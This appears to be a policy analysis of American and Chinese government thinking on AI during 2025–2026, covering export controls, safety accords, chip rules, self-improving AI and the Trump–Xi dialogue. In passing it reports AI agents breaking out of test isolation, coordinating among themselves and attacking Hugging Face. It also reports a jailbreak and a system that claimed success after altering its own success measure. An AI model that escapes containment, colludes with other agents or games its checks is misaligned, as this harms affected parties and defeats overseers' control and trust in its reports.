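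Both advisers came from venture capital, and investors in AI companies benefit from light regulation. Sacks's firm had to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings when he joined the government, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report). This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it. He kept to his position, warning in January 2026 that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose the race, according to Fortune (2026).

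### How close this came to Beijing's view

China's State Council published its AI+ programme a month after the Action Plan. The two governments' main concerns that year looked like this:

| Subject | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Use at home | Speed up adoption, mostly through private companies | Raise use of new devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 |
| Use abroad | Get other countries to depend on American technology | Help developing countries acquire AI |
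| Chips | Stay ahead, and sell widely to friendly countries | Become self-sufficient |
| Robots | Build up domestic manufacturing | Develop embodied AI as a future industry |
| Danger | "Hand-wringing" to Vance, though the plan called for research on control | "Unprecedented" risks, according to Xi |

A Chinese official could have agreed with most of Krishnan's account of the race. Both governments were treating AI as a general-purpose technology whose benefits depend on wide use, and the US position had changed more than China's to get there. Sacks and Krishnan rejected the idea, influential under Biden, that AGI was close, and Sacks saw little sign that whoever led the race would gain a lasting advantage.

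The similarity had less effect on what the two countries built. American companies were already spending enormous sums on AGI, so the White House could ignore it without slowing them down. Chinese companies follow official priorities more closely and had less money and fewer chips, so a lack of official interest probably affected them more.

On danger, the leaders had moved apart. Only ten weeks separated Vance's complaint about hand-wringing from Xi's warning.

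### Claude Mythos and the June directive

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, an ability that can be used to repair systems or to break into them. UDN's *白宮AI內鬥曝光！黃仁勳等人直接找上川普遊說 屢擋監管惹不滿*, a Taiwanese summary of the Journal's report, quotes a senior official who compared Mythos to a wildly flashing red warning light. Officials spent several days and nights on urgent calls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was particularly worried that AI-led attacks could devastate the banking system.

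A White House team had spent months preparing an executive order that would have put new models through an extended government review. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute phone call to scrap it. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had not expected this, and they persuaded Trump to sign a weaker version on 2 June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a clause stating that the signed order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

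Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Hoefer, 2026). Officials had earlier asked Anthropic not to release its latest models but failed to persuade it, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Hoefer also mentions reports that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had prompted the directive.

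ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the resulting system as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". The Center for American Progress also argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. No law required companies to get approval, but after June every laboratory knew that the government might withdraw a model it had tried to delay, which was a good reason to consult officials first. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under a scheme that was still formally voluntary.

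These measures do not show that officials suddenly came to believe in AGI. Mythos alarmed them because of one skill, hacking, and someone can fear a program that breaks into banks while thinking AGI is decades away. Krishnan, who had ridiculed the idea of imminent AGI, helped negotiate early-access agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI before he left the White House at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*.

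The June directive's use of an export control also suggests that officials feared misuse, and it fits a belief that the most capable models are strategically valuable. Keeping a model from foreigners makes it harder for them to misuse it or learn from it, but does not stop it from escaping its developer's control. Officials may also have chosen an export control for convenience, because the Commerce Department could use an existing power immediately, while a licensing law would have needed Congress.

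Events in July made loss of control harder to ignore. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while being tested on their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

### Disagreement inside the government

Trump was not persuaded. In September, some lawmakers and heads of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown to prevent cyberattacks and other disasters. Trump had already called warnings about unregulated AI a "HOAX", and he now wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of a podcast Sacks co-hosts and told the audience that "the robots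 will not be taking over".

Bessent and Wiles had spent months trying to change Trump's mind. They met other officials almost daily to discuss AI's risks and possible safeguards, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, often joined them in pushing for more government scrutiny. UDN reports that aides struggled to convince Trump that AI had any serious risks. None of this shows that Bessent expected AGI soon. His best-documented fear was an attack on the banks, which a Treasury secretary would fear from any powerful hacking tool.

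Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March to co-chair a White House advisory council, but he kept his influence. In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that license drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Kahn replied that many industries do well under safety regulation. At the Pentagon, Emil Michael was also wary of regulation and of anything that might slow model development.

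The two groups clashed over a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, for an industry-funded regulator. Trump decided against it after speaking separately to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. According to UDN, the three feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would control the new body. They could have objected for that reason even if they had expected AGI within a year, so Trump's decision is poor evidence of anyone's forecasts.

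Some members of Congress supported a slowdown, while others were more concerned about chips reaching China. The Remote Access Security Act, still a proposal in mid-November, would have given the government clearer authority over foreigners who rent American computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, mentions predictions that Congress would closely scrutinize how the administration handled the diversion of chips to China.

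### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. He had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch the same day (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though Trump called it morally binding. Each company promised to set up an internal team to monitor what its models can do, work with an outside auditor, and have an independent committee oversee the checks. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

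The promises became more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December for the companies to have their teams and auditors in place, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards. The companies' controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", the kind of failure that occurred at Hugging Face. The administration was therefore asking companies to prevent one way of losing control of AI two and a half months after the president had dismissed the idea of AI taking over.

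Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the government's personnel office, defended this approach to Curi. He thought detailed legislation would quickly become obsolete and could have unintended effects. He and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. They are partly right, because executives who mislead investors about an auditor's findings can face penalties. But securities law protects investors, and it poses much less risk to a company when an accident harms other people.

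On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy, with Kupor as a co-chair. Its leader, Jay Clayton, was the director of national intelligence and had previously run the Securities and Exchange Commission. Vance and Bessent were also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group had 120 days to do its work, so its recommendations were due around the beginning of February 2027.

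Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump had come to see AI partly as a security matter. He may also have needed someone acceptable both to officials who favour more oversight and to those who oppose it, because the two groups would have to agree on recommendations. Kupor said "We need to win" and described their instructions as keeping America ahead without holding up innovation, while finding a safe way forward.

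### What the chip decisions suggest

The government's decisions about selling chips to China are credible evidence of what it believed, because they had real consequences. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 was much more powerful than anything Nvidia could previously sell there, and Chinese laboratories could have used it to train better models.

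The permission is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close and that the first country to build it will dominate, because someone who believed both would have blocked the sales, as Amodei urged. The decision fits Krishnan's idea of the race much better. He had argued in September that American chip sales take revenue from Chinese companies such as Huawei and so slow their progress. On this view, the United States gains by keeping Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia.

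Trump had other reasons to agree. The government would get money, Nvidia wanted the sales, and the chips were useful in trade negotiations. Axios had already pointed out that taking a share of such revenue leaves American companies with less to invest in the race the government wants them to win.

Few H200s reached China. Beijing had told its technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia chips, and in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre sales to China in its revenue forecast, according to the technology site HotHardware. The small number shipped reflects China's wish for self-sufficiency more than American beliefs, which are better inferred from what Trump was willing to sell.

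Eleven months later, on 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule restricting remote access, in which a company rents the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries even when they could not import them. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

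The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The limit is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s (12 million ÷ 15,800), close to the 750 H100s or H200s reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

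That is very little by the standards of frontier AI. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 2.8 million chip hours, which 750 similar chips could supply in about five months. But if each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, those 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the threshold at which Biden's order made companies report their training runs. The drafters were therefore trying to restrict much more than a Chinese attempt to build AGI. They exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, which suggests they were aiming at AI development and not Chinese business in general.

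The rule fits a belief that computing power gives a country a strategic advantage and that even a moderately large amount is worth denying to China. That belief is closer to the Biden administration's view of power than to Krishnan's. But someone could support the rule without believing in AGI, because Chinese companies could also use rented chips for military work or to serve customers who might otherwise choose American AI. The rule could also benefit American companies, because it requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but generally exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports the transaction.

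The decision was also not unanimous. In its announcement, the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The rule is therefore better evidence of the Treasury's view of China than of the Commerce Department's, and we shouldn't assume that Trump had changed his mind since he approved the H200 sales.

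### Washington's expectations by December 2026

The administration had no official date for AGI. In 2025, Sacks and Krishnan publicly denied that it was imminent. Officials who favoured more oversight in 2026 did not need to dispute this, because Mythos already existed. Trump said in October that many people expected AI to affect human development more than the industrial revolution did, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The remark includes no date and doesn't distinguish AGI from AI already in use.

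The government mostly deferred to American companies on how to reach AGI, and those companies were betting on language models and automated research. The Action Plan supported robots to help manufacturing, not as a way to reach AGI. Officials' arguments in 2026 were mainly about what existing models could do to banks and computer networks, and much less about whether AI would soon improve itself.

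The clearest change was in officials' beliefs about power. In 2025 they hoped to gain an advantage by getting as many people as possible to use American AI. By the end of 2026 they were also willing to deny foreigners access to particular models and to limit how much computing power Chinese companies could rent without a licence. They still supported exports, and even the November announcement promised to promote American technology around the world, but they were now more willing to lose sales for the sake of a lead.

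Officials differed most on how dangerous AI was. Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross took the risks seriously, Sacks thought heavy regulation was the greater threat, and Trump usually sided with Sacks. Trump's own language was less consistent than his September posts suggest. At a rally in Arizona in mid-October, he said that someone needed to keep an eye on AI because it might become "too super", according to a second-hand Russian-language report in Kazpravda.kz. He may have been joking about the new name, but he had just created a task force to monitor AI.

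## 2026: Chinese laboratories and officials on self-improving AI and loss of control

While American officials argued about whether AI could escape human control, Chinese companies and party publications began to discuss the same question more openly. The vocabulary also changed at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory. In September 2025 it published research on a system that recorded how AI agents used tools and fed the recordings back into training. The institute claimed that the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian regards this as an attempt at recursive self-improvement, but the institute avoided the term and tied the work to the state's AI+ targets. A year later Ma Xingjun, who supervises research there, told the Chinese news site The Paper that his team was studying "safe recursive self-improvement".

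Chinese laboratories were therefore working on self-improvement before they talked about it. Counting their uses of the term would understate their interest in 2025 and might overstate how much it grew in 2026.

### What the companies claimed

In February 2026 the AI company MiniMax claimed that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code (code accepted into its own software). The figure is weak evidence about who decides what to build, since a person can plan a program and have AI write most of the code. MiniMax's Chinese peers consider it a purely commercial company, and it did not present the claim as a step towards AGI, saying only that it was near "infinite agent scaling". Qian notes that MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai were all investing heavily in coding agents, so the claim also advertised a product. It is better evidence of what Chinese companies do than of what they expect, because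 automating programming saves money whether or not AGI is coming.

Z.ai went much further. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, writes that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In 2023 Tang thought AI would need to be embodied to reach human level. He may still think so, but a company that wants its next model to train itself can't wait for robots, so he seems to have moved some way towards the American path.

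Tang was addressing his own staff, which makes the plan more credible than a sales pitch, but he also had reason to impress engineers he wanted to keep and shareholders who were likely to hear about it. In the same message he promised what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI systems make decisions. This is only a promise so far, but if Z.ai spends the money, it will be a costly signal that a leading Chinese company is worried about control.

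Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, takes a leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, speaking to investors at a closed-door meeting in May 2026 as showing that he is devoted to building AGI. Founders have a reason to say such things to investors, but Liang had said much the same in 2023 and 2024, when DeepSeek had no outside investors, so he probably meant it. Those earlier statements also mean that the leak is not evidence that he changed his mind in 2026.

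Yao Shunyu of Tencent called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. This could mean that any sensible laboratory would use AI to build better AI, a much weaker claim than that the process will run out of control. Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and its messaging app, so it has less need than a start-up to excite investors about AGI, and Yao's tone is correspondingly cooler.

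The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier on this. He cited DeepSeek, Moonshot (whose stated goals are AGI and globalisation), and other laboratories that had talked about self-improvement on earnings calls. The earnings calls are his weakest evidence, because companies use them to persuade shareholders. Chorzempa also thinks that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to alignment and security problems. A laboratory with that attitude might expect self-improving AI soon and still spend very little on controlling it.

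### AGI without superintelligence

Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but not far surpass them. This matters because the worst fears about control concern systems much more capable than their supervisors. A company that expects AI to become about as good as its engineers can plan to supervise it much as it supervises them. Ma describes the final aim of alignment similarly, as managing AI agents the way we manage people.

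Some engineers in China's top laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed distant. They thought the technology was still immature, and their own models trailed American ones by months or more. Qian told the newspaper that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are further ahead, and that Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of evaluating AI's effects on society.

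The generalisation by jacquesthibs has important exceptions. Eddie Wu named superintelligence as Alibaba's goal in 2025. Z.ai's plan is also hard to reconcile with a belief that AI will stop at the human level, because there is no obvious reason why progress would stop there if a model can train its successor.

A Chinese engineer could reply that self-improvement runs into other limits first. A preprint by scientists in China, posted on 10 September 2026 and described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, ranks systems by how far they direct their own improvement:

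- At Level 1, people lead the work.
- At the levels above it, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
- At Level 5, it can also change the method by which it improves itself.

The preprint acknowledges that such systems might need enormous computing power and human supervision, and that the cost of developing them could exceed the benefit. Developers would also have to tell whether a system had really improved or had only learned to exploit the tests. Ma has seen such exploitation in his experiments, where an AI system sometimes reported that it had finished a task when it had altered the measure of success.

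*递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* ("Recursive self-improvement (RSI) becomes AI's new buzzword", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts most current systems at Level 2 or 3. It lists two further obstacles: models forget old skills as they learn new ones, and research judgement is hard to automate. The forecasts it reports for superintelligence range from three to ten years.

Huxiu mainly suspects that the warnings serve commercial interests. It argues that only the largest companies can afford elaborate safety reviews, so calling for these reviews helps protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. The same companies say that stronger AI is needed to defend against dangerous AI, which justifies still more investment. This may explain why the warnings are convenient for the companies, but it doesn't show whether they are true. Huxiu also suspects that Nvidia has a commercial motive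 for dismissing the warnings, since it sells the chips used for AI.

### Computing power and the lag behind American models

A laboratory can only improve its models as fast as it can test new ideas, and testing takes chips. For example, the Olmo 3 developers used about 9,200 chip hours each time they tested a single setting. If an AI researcher proposed 100 experiments of that size, a laboratory with 100,000 similar chips to spare could finish them in about nine hours, while one with 1,000 would need 38 days, however good the proposals were.

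According to Thompson, China is significantly behind the United States in computing power and in building data centres. Alibaba's 2025 spending plan was already much smaller than Amazon's. The shortage leaves the leaders of Chinese companies less able to act on the American theory of how to reach AGI, but it doesn't show that they are insincere about AGI.

Chinese models lag US models by less than one might expect from the difference in spending, at least on the abilities Chinese companies have tried hardest to match.

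| American model | Chinese counterpart | Time between them | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | About six months | Epoch AI's guess at how far DeepSeek trailed overall |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A Z.ai system, August 2026 | About four months | Z.ai's claim to have matched it at finding security flaws |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | A Moonshot model, November 2026 | About five months, with a small gap remaining | One benchmark of cyber skills |

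These figures measure different things and don't form a trend. The last comes from *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI. He reports that Moonshot's model came within a few points of Mythos 5 even though the company had removed dangerous cyber-related material from its training data. Hacking is also an easier field for a lagging lab to catch up in, because a program can check whether an attack worked, and reinforcement learning works well with that kind of check. A Chinese model could be five months behind at hacking and much further behind at planning research.

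Chinese companies also kept releasing some of their best models for anyone to download. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way in July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model at the time, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). In November the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the cyberspace regulator co-hosts, made open-source software its main theme. Kyle Chan had proposed that an end to such releases would be one sign that Beijing was sprinting for AGI, so by that test Beijing was still not doing so.

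### Mythos as a threat and a target

When Anthropic announced Mythos, Chinese officials responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to the Wall Street Journal. Tang Jie told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have an equivalent before the end of the year, and in August Z.ai said it had one. Officials evidently thought it was dangerous for Americans to have Mythos's hacking skills, and that the same skills would be useful to China.

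Regulators also considered treating China's own models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk quotes a Reuters report of 7 July that they were thinking of restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced ones, a month after Washington imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic. Doing so would be credible evidence that they see the models this way, because it would sacrifice some of the worldwide reach that open models have given Chinese companies. ChinaTalk thought it plausible that the first Chinese equivalent of Mythos would be released online immediately, that ministries and trusted companies would get it first, or that the state would keep it secret.

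Senior Chinese scientists also worried about hackers. In April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met Western colleagues at the Royal Society in London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute. They signed a statement warning that groups with little technical skill could acquire some of a state's hacking abilities within a year. The forecast gives a very early date for a serious danger, but that danger is misuse, which doesn't require AGI or a system that disobeys its owner.

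### The regulator and Xi on human control

China's cyberspace regulator had already warned in the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updates annually, that AI might undergo sudden leaps in intelligence. Such a system could obtain resources, copy itself and develop self-awareness without human help. It might then seek power and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", in the Wall Street Journal's translation. Few American officials had included such dramatic warnings in a government document.

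The regulator's next edition, published on 14 September 2026, described AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive. It presented these as abilities that systems were already acquiring, whereas the 2025 passage was about what AI might do "in the future". Cowhig (2026) reports in *Preventing AI Doomsday?* that Chinese rules for AI agents from May 2026 also name loss of control during operation as a danger, but he was quoting an answer from ChatGPT, so the exact wording is uncertain.

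At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi asked, in the Global Times translation, "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for keeping AI under human control at all times. He distinguished "endogenous" risks, which arise within the technology, from "derivative" risks, which come from its use.

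ChinaTalk concluded that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the highest level of policy. That may be right, but much of the wording came from his April 2025 remarks and his Global AI Governance Initiative. The message was more prominent this time because he raised human control with an international audience at China's main AI conference.

In the same speech Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as criticism of American chip controls. He also wanted China to have a larger role in setting the rules. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) reports that 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members at the conference, and that China promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars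 over five years. Xi's concern about control may be sincere, but it also helps China present itself as the responsible power.

On 24 July, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary on the attack on Hugging Face, signed Zhong Yan. It compares OpenAI's agents to a student who leaves the examination room to search the teacher's office for the answers. It argues that the agents had no malice, but kept pursuing a goal and had the tools to remove whatever was in the way. It adds that checking that every sentence an agent writes is harmless would not have been enough, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to something the agent's designers never imagined.

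This is a good account of one way to lose control of AI, and it could have appeared in an American safety paper. Zhong then cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI completely escaping control at 10% to 20%, and also presents the view of the sceptic Yann LeCun. Zhong blames the accident on an American preference for markets over safety, criticises the European Union for regulating too strictly, and says that countries must never respond to the risk by refusing to develop AI.

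### September's replies to American alarm

American warnings reached Chinese readers with less editing than *AI 2027* had received in 2025. On 10 September a *Global Times* report, which Cowhig translated from the site Guangming Online, said that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. He wrote that self-improvement had begun across the industry and, without restraint, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI.

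State security minister Chen Yixin set out a different view in state media the next day. He described AI as the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The dangers he discussed included threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited AI. This list may reflect his job as much as any view of the technology, since a security minister would naturally emphasise espionage and sabotage. But many American officials hold a view close to his, that AI is the main field of competition for power.

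On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and as part of a Cold War strategy for holding back a rival. The same day, the regulator released its new framework, with its warning about deceptive AI. The two positions can be reconciled. Amodei had asked for restraint, but he had also written that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" to the world and that Washington should keep restricting chips. Any Chinese official would have rejected that combination, even one deeply worried about self-improving AI.

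State media kept up this line in late November, after a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would panic about AI and restrain its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* called the article closer to fiction than analysis. It said that Americans were bogged down in a debate about whether to slow AI "arbitrarily", while discussion in China was more clear-eyed. But it also repeated the official formula about strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable.

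### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

By then *Qiushi* itself had published the year's starkest warning. According to jacquesthibs, it said in mid-November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The American version of this idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, starting a cycle of recursive self-improvement.

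The phrase *Qiushi* used, 智能爆发, may not mean "intelligence explosion", since some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". When Huxiu explained Good's theory in September, it used 智能爆炸, which contains the ordinary word for an explosion. But the rest of the *Qiushi* passage supports the stronger meaning, because it describes a threat to human survival, which a burst of useful new products would hardly pose.

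Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The main possible counterexample is a February interview in *People's Daily* with the scientist Zeng Yi about superintelligence. Zeng said that current methods of teaching a model human values would probably fail with superintelligence, and that haste could lead humanity into a disaster from which it would never recover. He wanted to slow down slightly and ensure safety first. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), had the words "Better slow than sorry" in its headline. But Sheehan's description probably still holds, because Zeng was a scientist giving his own opinion and had warned of such risks for years.

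Others may read the November article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Jacquesthibs notes that it doesn't call for slowing down. The regulator had warned of AI competing with humans for control more than a year earlier, so the idea was not new to the Chinese state, although *Qiushi* gave it a more prestigious place.

The journal prints articles by many kinds of author, and an article's prestige depends on who wrote it. In May it published one by Yu Xiaohui, who runs a state research institute, on AI as a strategic question for China. In July, two days before Xi's speech in Shanghai, it ran a commentary on keeping technology a human tool by Wen Ping, a pen name according to Sinocism's translation. A minister's warning about human survival would be much stronger evidence of the leadership's views than the same warning from an academic.

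The two readings of the November article are compatible, since Sheehan was judging its language and the other reading is about what the government will do. The party's leading theory journal probably would not print a claim about human extinction that the party's leaders considered absurd. But if they had decided to act on it, we would expect new limits on training or a different answer to American proposals. Less than two weeks later, the *Global Times* was mocking talk of a slowdown.

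On 19 November two scholars from Zhejiang province published an essay in Guangming Daily on the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. Most of it is about education, networks and data for developing countries, but near the beginning they quote Xi's questions from July and add that the world should guard against AI getting out of control. Loyal writers had begun to mention loss of control in passing, which makes the phrase more common and any single use of it less informative.

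### Danger and arrival

Chinese officials' views changed more on the dangers of AI than on when AGI will arrive. Between April 2025 and November 2026 they went from warning of unspecified "unprecedented" risks to naming deception, loss of control and a threat to human survival. Several of these warnings came from different parts of the state, and the regulator's came before Americans' alarm in 2026, so they were more than a diplomatic reply to Washington. Officials still gave no date for AGI. Sheehan told Thompson that AI had become the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they judge each new development without assuming, as many Americans do, that it leads to AGI.

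Some people in Chinese companies have been more specific. Chen Deli of DeepSeek told the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, according to a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He thought this would profoundly disrupt society and wanted AI companies to warn people which jobs would disappear first. A system that could do most jobs would meet many definitions of AGI, so this amounts to a forecast of its arrival between about 2035 and 2045. Tang's two-year plan suggests he expects important progress sooner, although self-improving AI need not reach human level in two years.

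The government has begun to prepare for a milder version of what Chen described. On 24 October 2026 the State Council told provinces to keep the AI+ programme "employment-friendly", Colville reports. Provinces should be cautious about introducing AI in industries that employ many people, and should assess the risk to jobs before approving projects likely to cause major shocks. Companies should consider giving workers advance notice and a transition period. This is the clearest case in 2026 of Chinese officials asking for AI to spread more slowly in any part of the economy, and their reason was unemployment. Officials would need these measures even if AI became only somewhat better at office and factory work, so the document isn't evidence that they expect AGI.

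## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 and what they agreed on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they did not agree to limit what either country builds. Each government published its own account of the meetings, and the differences between these accounts often reveal more about the two governments' expectations than the agreements do.

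### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to China on 13 to 15 May was the first by a US president in nearly nine years. The White House presented it mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. The first result in its fact sheet was that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Chinese officials use almost the same phrase but add "respect", as Ambassador Xie Feng did in a November speech covered by ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

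The two governments may want different things from this stability. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Xi emphasised stability in order to extend the trade-war truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The phrase applies to the whole relationship, so both leaders could agree to it without taking a position on AI.

Observers expected the leaders to discuss AI, among other subjects. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious and described the promise of the newly announced consultation channels as uncertain. The meeting's clearest contribution was a timetable. Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, and CSIS expected the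 two men to meet four times that year.

### Washington in September

Officials prepared the AI part of the September summit during trade talks. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, covers AI in one short sentence, which states only that the teams also held dialogues on it. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

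On the morning of the summit, Trump lowered expectations, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and adding, "That is China’s position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi nevertheless urged AI safeguards at the White House that day and spoke of keeping the technology under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump may have meant only that neither government wanted to slow down its own companies. That would have been roughly true, since China's foreign ministry had dismissed American calls for a slowdown ten days earlier, but Xi did want something done about safety.

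The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry published its account the next day.

| Subject | The White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A US–China "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A China–US "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
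| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The first three rows match so closely that officials probably negotiated one text and each government then inserted its own name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Analysts told CBS there had been no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

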